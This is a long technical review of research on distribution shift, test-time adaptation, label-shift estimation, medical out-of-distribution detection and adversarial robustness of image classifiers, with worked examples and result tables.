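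Inside a network, an image passes through many channels, each of which responds to some pattern. For each channel, batch normalisation subtracts a mean μ and divides by a standard deviation:

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During training, μ and σ² come from the current batch of images. Afterwards they normally stay frozen at averages from the training set. If every test image is foggy, a channel's values may all move in the same direction, and the frozen mean no longer centres them. Later layers then receive values outside the range they learned to handle. Recomputing μ and σ² on the foggy images brings the values back, and it requires no labels.

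A mean computed from only a few images is unreliable, so Schneider and colleagues mixed it with the training mean:

μ = N/(N+n) · μ_train + n/(N+n) · μ_test

The variance follows the same formula. The number of test images is n, and N is the weight given to the training statistics, counted in images. If the training mean is 0, the test mean is 2, N is 16 and n is 48, the combined mean is 16/64 × 0 + 48/64 × 2 = 1.5. With one test image instead of 48, it would be 2/17, or about 0.12. Nado and colleagues used only the test batch (N = 0), with 100 or 500 images per batch in their main experiments.

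Researchers usually report ImageNet-C results as mean corruption error. For each corruption, they divide the model's error by that of AlexNet, an older network, and then average the 15 ratios. A model that does as badly as AlexNet scores 100%. The table shows the scores that Schneider and colleagues measured for three versions of ResNet-50.

| Training | No adaptation | 8 test images | Thousands of test images |
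|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 |

The ordinary network's accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. Adapting to even a single test image lowered its error score to 71.4%. All 25 pretrained models in a standard software library improved, typically by about ten points. Nado and colleagues reached 60.28% with an ordinary ResNet-50.

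Nado and colleagues also found that calibration improved along with accuracy on corrupted images. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the Brier score of an ensemble of ten networks with recomputed statistics hardly changed as the corruption became more severe. One concern is that a model's prediction for an image now depends on the other images in its batch. They found that the statistics from the first batch of each corrupted set could be reused for all later batches with only a marginal loss in performance, which removes most of that dependence.

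They were frank about where the method fails:

- It made a network pretrained on 300 million images worse on ImageNet-C.
- On ImageNetV2 it lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 62.0% to 58.3%, although calibration improved.
- On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 gets them wrong, accuracy barely moved (1.80% to 1.87%).

Schneider and colleagues found much the same on ImageNet-A, where error stayed above 99%. When they shuffled the corruptions so that each batch contained a mixture, the benefit almost vanished, with error falling only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Nado and colleagues still saw better calibration with up to 19 types of corruption at once, so mixed batches may reduce accuracy gains more than calibration gains. The method suits a road camera in a long hailstorm, where the corruption stays the same, better than a website that receives photographs from thousands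 of strangers.

The idea predated both papers. A reviewer of Schneider and colleagues' paper, published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2020, noted that its core method was very close to earlier work on adaptive batch normalisation. The two papers added evidence that the method works on the standard robustness benchmarks. Comparing it with AugMix or DeepAugment on those benchmarks is slightly unfair, because the usual rules allow a model to see only one test image at a time. Schneider and colleagues proposed reporting scores both with and without adaptation.

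Their results also bear on the dispute about artificial tests. Recomputing means and variances recovers so much accuracy that the network's learned features must still be present in the corrupted images, only badly scaled. The same correction helps little on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, so they concluded that the features themselves are the problem there. ImageNet-C therefore partly measures a scaling fault that many natural shifts do not cause.

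### From certainty to Tent

Recomputing the statistics does not change the network's learned parameters. The poster "Certainty as Supervision for Test-Time Adaptation" proposed adjusting some of these as well, and its five authors developed the work into Tent, a widely used method (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020). After normalising each channel, a batch normalisation layer multiplies it by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. Tent recomputes the statistics on each test batch, then adjusts these scales and shifts, which make up less than 1% of the parameters, to make the network's predictions more certain.

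Entropy, H = −Σ p log p summed over the classes, measures how uncertain a prediction is. With two classes, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and a 90–10 prediction has 0.33. More certain predictions are right more often, so lowering entropy can substitute for labels. For a single image, entropy can be lowered trivially by putting all the probability on the most probable class. Tent avoids this by making one adjustment for a whole batch.

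On ImageNet-C, Tent reduced the plain error rate to 44.0%, from 49.9% with recomputed statistics alone. It also cut the error of a network trained on photographs of house numbers and tested on handwritten digits from 18.2% to 10.0% after one pass through the test data. Tent makes a network more confident in its answers, which is of little help when most of them are wrong, and in the opposite direction it raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

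Tent is an awkward fit for a workshop about uncertainty because it is designed to make a model more confident when its inputs are least familiar. *The Over-Certainty Phenomenon* (2024) describes how methods that reduce entropy also leave models badly calibrated, and proposes an adaptation method that recalibrates them. According to the survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), Tent introduced the idea of adapting using only the model and the test data, and many later methods build on it. Several of these try to stop errors from accumulating. EATA's developers found that adapting on very uncertain inputs can hurt performance.

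### Estimating label shift

*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, a poster by Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), covers how to estimate the new class frequencies under label shift from unlabelled data. For each class y, the task is to estimate the weight w(y) = p_new(y) / p_train(y).

The first of the two estimators, black box shift estimation (BBSE), uses only the classifier's final answers. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, and this month it flags 34% of all patients. If q is the share of patients who are ill, then 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.34, so q is 0.2. If 10% were ill in the training data, the weight is 0.2/0.1 = 2 for illness and 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89 for health. Applying these weights raises a predicted 50% chance of illness to 69%. With more classes, the calculation requires inverting the confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier gives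 each answer for each true class.

The second, maximum likelihood label shift (MLLS), uses the predicted probabilities f(x) themselves. It chooses the weights that maximise the average, over the new inputs, of

log Σ_y f_y(x) w(y)

MLLS uses the classifier's predicted probabilities, so it distinguishes a 55% prediction from a 99% one, whereas BBSE counts both as the same answer. MLLS also assumes that these probabilities are accurate. Other researchers had found that it did worse than BBSE with an ordinary neural network but clearly better after recalibration, and Garg and colleagues explained why.

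MLLS provably converges to the true weights as data accumulate if the classifier is calibrated and its confusion matrix is invertible. Calibration here is stricter than usual, requiring that among all inputs given the same full list of class probabilities, each class occurs with the frequency listed. Without this calibration, the bound on the estimation error has two terms. One shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of unlabelled inputs, and the other depends on the miscalibration and does not shrink as more unlabelled inputs are added.

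The two estimators are linked because a confusion matrix is itself a crude means of calibration. Replacing each prediction with the frequencies of the true classes among inputs that got the same answer makes the predictions calibrated but coarse. When Garg and colleagues gave MLLS these coarse predictions, it performed about as well as BBSE. With a finer method of recalibration, its mean squared error was two to ten times lower, depending on the size of the shift. They concluded that the advantage of MLLS comes from the calibration rather than from maximising the likelihood.

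Both estimators depend on each class still looking the same. If a new scanner arrives in the same month as an epidemic, the flagging rates of 90% and 20% no longer hold and neither estimator is reliable. The corrections can also interfere with each other. When one class becomes more common, the average activations in a batch change even though the images in each class look the same, and recomputing the batch statistics would remove a real signal.

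### The effect of web-scale training

Results in the posters already suggested that much larger training sets would change these findings. Hendrycks and colleagues report that pretraining on about a billion Instagram images cut a large network's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%. They did not count this in favour of pretraining, because Instagram is full of the paintings and drawings that ImageNet's annotators were told to leave out. ImageNet-R may therefore not have been a shift at all for that network. Taori and colleagues did count models trained on extra data as robust on ImageNet-R, by up to 29.1 points. Their approach suits a user who needs drawings recognised, but a researcher who wants to know how a model copes with something unfamiliar is better served by that of Hendrycks and colleagues.

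The question became more pressing in 2021, when OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned web images. CLIP matched an ordinary ResNet on ImageNet and was far more accurate on ImageNet-R. Developers of the large models of 2025 and 2026 seldom publish their training images, so outsiders usually cannot check whether such a test set is new to a model. High scores on ImageNet-C or ImageNet-R are still useful, but they are weaker evidence of generalisation than they were for a network trained only on ImageNet.

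Adapting batch normalisation has become less useful for a similar reason. Schneider and colleagues found that it reduced one network's mean corruption error from 66.6% to 56.7%. After pretraining on Instagram images, the same network's error barely changed, from 51.7% to 51.6%, and a larger network's error rose from 45.7% to 47.3%. Nado and colleagues suggested that the statistics of a huge training set already reflect images like the corrupted ones. Most large models are now transformers, which normally use layer normalisation. It computes statistics separately for each input, so there are no frozen values to replace, although Tent can still adjust the scales and shifts. These changes affect label shift less, because even a web-scale training set does not contain the future rate of an illness at a particular hospital.

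## Out-of-distribution detection and adversarial robustness

Tent and the label shift estimators assume that every new input belongs to one of the classes the network was trained on. But a chest X-ray system may receive a picture of a hand, or an X-ray showing a lung disease missing from its training data, in which case the safest response is to withhold a diagnosis. Some of the workshop's papers tested whether a detector can recognise such inputs. Others studied inputs altered by an attacker, and one of these papers used a method that also relies on refusing to answer.

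### Unfamiliar medical images

*A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang et al., 2020) compared OOD detectors on four types of medical image. It sorted unfamiliar images into images unrelated to the task, incorrectly prepared images, and correctly taken images of something absent from the training data, such as a new disease. Co-author Joseph Paul Cohen presented the work in a contributed talk.

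| Familiar images | Unrelated | Incorrectly prepared | Absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal chest X-rays | photographs, digits, noise, X-rays of other body parts | side views, other angles, children's X-rays | enlarged heart, nodule, mass, collapsed lung |
| Side-view chest X-rays | the same | other angles, children's X-rays | the same four conditions |
| Retinal photographs | photographs, digits, noise | poor-quality images | images from a glaucoma dataset |
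| Lymph node tissue | photographs, digits, noise, blood cells | other kinds of tissue | no suitable data |

The simplest detectors reuse the diagnostic network. One flags an image if the network's highest class probability is below a threshold. The Mahalanobis detector fits a bell-shaped distribution to the network's intermediate features for each class and flags images whose features lie far from all of these distributions. A binary classifier learns from examples to tell the features of familiar images from those of unfamiliar ones. Other detectors need a second network, an autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct familiar images. If it reconstructs an image badly, the image is probably unfamiliar.

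All the detectors used some unfamiliar images to set their thresholds. Cao and colleagues took these from different sources than the test images, because a hospital can't know in advance what unfamiliar images it will receive. With frontal X-rays, for example, they drew three of 14 groups of unrelated images for training and tested on the other 11. Half of the test images were familiar, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

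Many detectors were good at identifying unrelated and incorrectly prepared images in the chest and retinal tests, but none did significantly better than guessing on unseen diseases in chest X-rays. The binary classifier had the best average accuracy, and the Mahalanobis detector also beat every autoencoder overall. Cao and colleagues recommended the binary classifier as the default, but suspected that it did well partly because it was trained on a variety of unfamiliar images.

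The ranking was nearly the reverse of one that other researchers had obtained on ordinary photographs using some of the same code, so a detector's performance on photographs is a poor guide to its value in a clinic. The autoencoders were also at a disadvantage because their images were shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, which may erase a small nodule.

Testing on equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images makes detectors look more useful than they would be in practice. If one image in 100 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 10% of the familiar ones, only one in 12 flagged images is unfamiliar.

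Medical benchmarks from 2025 still show large differences between tasks. They usually report the AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The detector in *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reached 0.91 on images of bowel tissue but only 0.73 on a set of skin diseases. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a collection of medical imaging benchmarks, reports false positive rates from under 10% to almost 97% at a 95% true positive rate, depending on the detector and the test images.

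Cao and colleagues counted a change in how a hospital takes its images as a reason to reject them. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) has a separate category for images that show a familiar condition but come from a different device, protocol or population. This distinction matters because a detector that rejects every image from a new scanner would reject many that the network could diagnose correctly.

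### Why likelihood misleads, and Likelihood Regret

Some detectors use a generative model, which learns the distribution of the training images without labels. Variational autoencoders (VAEs) are models of this kind, but they do not reliably give unfamiliar images the low likelihood one would expect. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) studied why in *Likelihood Regret*, the workshop's first spotlight, and proposed a different score.

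A VAE has an encoder, which turns an image x into a distribution q over short codes z, and a decoder, which turns a code back into a distribution over images. Nobody can compute the exact likelihood of an image, so training maximises a lower bound on its logarithm:

L(x) = E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x), p(z))

The first term rewards codes from which the decoder can recover the image. The second penalises codes that are unusual under the prior p(z).

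Xiao and colleagues trained a VAE on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animal and vehicle images, and measured how many bits per pixel value it needed to describe various images. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. The VAE needed 4.12 for CIFAR-10 test images, 3.63 for images of house numbers and 2.49 for images of a single colour. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the average house number image took about 1,500 fewer bits than the average CIFAR-10 test image.

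One explanation from earlier research is that simple images get a high likelihood because their pixels are easy to predict. A biased coin shows how the most probable outcome can be untypical. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads. That sequence is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads, but so many sequences have roughly 60 heads that one of them will almost certainly occur. In the same way, a plain grey square can have a high likelihood without resembling any training image.

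Likelihood Regret measures how much the likelihood improves when the encoder is free to specialise in one image:

LR(x) = L(x, encoder refitted to x) − L(x, original encoder)

The method refits the encoder to each image and keeps the decoder fixed. Refitting gains little for a familiar image, because the original encoder already finds a nearly optimal code, but it gains more for an unfamiliar image, because the initial code is usually poor. Refitting the decoder too would let the model memorise any image. When Xiao and colleagues tried this, the AUROC for house numbers fell from 0.875 to 0.195.

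The table gives the AUROC for a VAE trained on CIFAR-10. The complexity score corrects the likelihood using the image's size after PNG compression. The likelihood ratio compares the VAE's likelihood with that of a second VAE trained on randomly perturbed images.

| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Complexity score | Likelihood ratio | Likelihood Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.008 | 0.994 | 0.792 | 0.998 |
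| House numbers | 0.193 | 0.912 | 0.265 | 0.875 |
| Rooms and buildings (LSUN) | 0.494 | 0.624 | 0.632 | 0.691 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.465 | 0.641 | 0.447 | 0.714 |
| Random noise | 1 | 0.032 | 1 | 0.994 |
| Single colour | 0.258 | 1 | 0.470 | 0.974 |

With a VAE trained on pictures of clothing, Likelihood Regret scored at least 0.988 on all seven test sets. It was more consistent than the complexity score, which did better on house numbers but failed on noise because the large file size of noise images outweighs their low likelihood.

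Xiao and colleagues wrote that their score had no failure case, but this overstates its results on faces and rooms, which they attributed to textures similar to those in CIFAR-10. A person could tell a face from a truck at least as easily as a house number from a truck, so the score still depends more on texture than on content. It is also specific to VAEs, whereas the competing scores had worked well on other generative models. Refitting took less than 0.3 seconds per image, about as long as estimating the likelihood.

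### Lowering confidence on attacked images

The standard defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, which teaches the network to label altered images correctly. The designer sets a maximum size ε for the alterations, such as 0.03 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. Attackers can often succeed with slightly larger alterations or with alterations of another kind.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (CCAT), blamed this on the demand for high confidence throughout the permitted range, which gives the network no sensible pattern to continue outside it. CCAT, the subject of the first contributed talk, instead teaches the network to become less certain as the alteration grows. For an alteration of size s and K classes, the training target is

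λ · (true label) + (1 − λ) · (1/K for every class), where λ = (1 − min(1, s/ε))^10

With ten classes, an alteration of a tenth of the maximum size gives λ = 0.35, and the target assigns the true class a probability of 41%. At half the maximum size, λ is 0.001 and every class gets a probability of almost exactly 10%. Half of each training batch consists of unaltered images with their normal labels. In use, the network rejects any input on which its confidence is too low.

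The table compares CCAT with adversarial training on the same mixture of altered and unaltered images. Both networks could use a confidence threshold, and the table gives the percentage of errors among images that pass it. SVHN is the dataset of house numbers.

| Test | SVHN, adversarial training | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 2.5 | 2.1 | 15.5 | 6.7 |
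| Alterations as in training | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| The same, up to twice as large | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| Limit on total (Euclidean) change | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| Changes to a few pixels | 73.6 | 3.5 | 74.4 | 23.0 |
| Changes to the border only | 33.6 | 3.7 | 78.7 | 66.1 |

CCAT helps most against kinds of attack not used in training. Against the kind used in training, it did slightly worse on CIFAR-10 than adversarial training, and TRADES, another defence with a much larger network, had an error of only 43.5%. CCAT also rejected every image made by adjusting random noise to raise the network's confidence, while adversarial training let through 86.3% of these on SVHN. Detecting such images is a harder test of OOD detection than the one Cao and colleagues used, in which no attack had altered the unfamiliar images.

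The usual measure of robustness doesn't suit a defence that can reject inputs, because it counts every altered image that the network labels wrongly, even one it would have rejected. But ignoring rejected images would favour a network that rejects nearly everything. Stutz and colleagues therefore set the rejection threshold using only unaltered images, so that the network rejected at most 1% of those it classified correctly, and then counted errors among the inputs the network accepted.

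The attack also has to suit the defence. An ordinary attack looks for any wrong answer, and CCAT would reject many of the results for low confidence, which makes it look safer than it is. Stutz and colleagues looked for confident wrong answers and kept the worst result for each image from 84 attempts with seven attacks. On SVHN, relying on a single attempt would have understated the error much more for CCAT than for adversarial training. The most effective single attempt produced an error of 23.6% for CCAT, compared with 39.1% from all attempts together. For adversarial training, the two figures were 52.1% and 56.0%.

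### Re-testing published defences

Researchers had long tested their own defences with attacks they tuned themselves, and others often broke those defences later. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) addressed this problem with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. The paper was also a spotlight at the workshop.

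AutoAttack combines four attacks that work in different ways, because a defence can defeat one kind of search without being robust. Many attacks follow the gradient, which measures how small changes to the pixels affect the network's output. If the network is extremely confident, the computed gradient can round to zero and the search stalls, even though adversarial examples exist nearby. One of the four attacks avoids this problem by using only the network's outputs. An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly and all four attacks fail.

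Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 models from 35 papers, most of them from recent leading conferences. The table compares their results with the published robust accuracy.

| Defences | Tests | Lower than published | Lower by over 10 points | Lower by over 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 49 | 48 | 13 | 8 |
| Randomised | 9 | 9 | 7 | 2 |

The median drop among the deterministic defences was about four points, so most of the published figures were only moderately too high. However, one defence for handwritten digits fell from 64.25% to zero, and one for CIFAR-10 fell from 66.9% to 26.9%, below the 44.0% of an adversarially trained network from 2018. The only defence that did not drop differed from its published figure by 0.03 points.

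AutoAttack gives only an upper limit on robustness, so Croce and Hein recommended it as a minimum test. In their own tests, it left one network with 18.5% robust accuracy, but a longer run of one of its four attacks reduced this to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. AutoAttack also counts any wrong answer as a successful attack, so it doesn't replace the separate evaluation that CCAT needs.

RobustBench, a public ranking of defences that uses AutoAttack as its standard test, followed within a year. The programme for *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems*, by Chen, Xie and colleagues, lists a contributed talk on it by Croce, Hein and two co-authors in May 2021. With a common ranking, people who propose a defence no longer choose the attack used to test it, but they can optimise the defence against a fixed test.

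Hein's invited talk, "Towards reliable and robust machine learning", opened the day's research programme. Its entry, *Keynote #1 Matthias Hein* (Hein, 2020), links to the recording but has no abstract. Hein also wrote a poster with Julian Bitterwolf and Alexander Meinke that combined OOD detection with adversarial robustness by studying provable worst-case guarantees for OOD detection.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

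In the CCAT experiments, the adversarially trained network made about twice as many errors on unaltered CIFAR-10 images as an ordinary one. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) had described a similar trade-off between accuracy and robustness among 18 ImageNet models. On the curve fitted to the best of them, as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, the pixel change needed for a particular attack falls from 0.046 to 0.016. Other researchers had constructed a theoretical example in which any highly accurate classifier must be vulnerable, and concluded that the trade-off might be unavoidable.

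In the spotlight paper *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued that the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness is not inherent. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes are 0.212 apart, almost seven times the usual attack size of 0.031. In SVHN, the gap is 0.094 after they removed three faulty images.

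Their proof relies on this separation. Suppose images from different classes are always at least 2r apart, and a classifier assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest image. If an attacker moves an image by less than r, it remains less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the label stays correct. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, well above 0.031. In the theoretical example of an unavoidable conflict, the classes overlap, so they lack this separation.

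The classifier in the proof requires every possible image of each class. This is a weakness because a network is trained on only a finite set of images, and the proof offers no way to learn the right boundary from them. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that the full distributions might contain closer pairs than the datasets do, but expected these to be rare.

In their experiments, practice lagged well behind. An ordinary network classified 93.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly and none of the attacked ones. An adversarially trained network classified 83.5% of the unaltered test images and 43.5% of the attacked ones correctly, compared with 99.8% of the unaltered training images. Yang and colleagues concluded that robust training generalises badly. Adding dropout to TRADES raised its accuracy on attacked images from 48.6% to 52.3% and hardly changed its accuracy on unaltered ones,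 which was 84.7% with dropout. The figures for attacked images come from a relatively short attack, so AutoAttack might well lower them, although a second attack led to similar conclusions.

Liang's invited talk, *Tradeoffs between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), sounds like the opposing case, but the only surviving abstract is for a talk Liang gave under the same title in April 2020. In that abstract, Liang identifies problems with generalisation as a major source of the conflict between robustness and accuracy, both for adversarial examples and for minority groups. The abstract describes cases where adding correctly labelled data makes a model worse, and where a larger model can be less accurate. It proposes robust self-training, which uses unlabelled data, as a remedy for adversarial examples.

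If the July talk followed the same lines, the disagreement was narrower than the titles suggest. Both sides attributed the conflict between accuracy and robustness to poor generalisation, and neither argument required the conflict to be unavoidable. They differed more over the remedy. Yang and colleagues found that robust self-training did not close the gap, but their version used only labelled data, omitting the unlabelled data central to Liang's remedy. Croce and Hein's results are more favourable to extra data. At the usual attack size, the most robust CIFAR-10 network they tested came from a paper by Carmon, Liang and others on unlabelled data. It had 59.5% robust accuracy and 89.7% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 44.0% and 87.1% for the adversarially trained network from 2018. The additional data improved both, although 89.7% is still below what ordinary training achieves.

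The title of Justin Gilmer's keynote, "Why Adversarial Examples Feel Like Bugs", appears to respond to a well-known 2019 paper. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* argues that networks rely on patterns that do predict the label, though people don't notice them and small changes to the input can reverse them. Robust training would then reduce accuracy because it discards useful information. The programme entry, Gilmer (2020), in *Keynote #5 Justin Gilmer*, links to a recording but has no abstract, so it is unclear from the entry how far Gilmer accepted this account. Gilmer also co-authored Hendrycks and colleagues' poster on natural shifts, which suggests an interest in robustness beyond deliberate attacks.

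The basic position, at least as taught, had changed little by February 2026. Bouniot's slides for a course on responsible AI, *Robust Machine Learning* (2026), presented training on adversarial examples as the main successful defence in practice and the conflict with accuracy as an open research question. The works cited on both points date from 2017 to 2019. The slides also described the largest change to any pixel as the most common measure of an attack's size. Yang and colleagues had warned in 2020 that limits of this kind cover only a small part of what an attacker could do. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model can withstand a sticker on a road sign, which changes a few pixels completely and leaves the rest unchanged.
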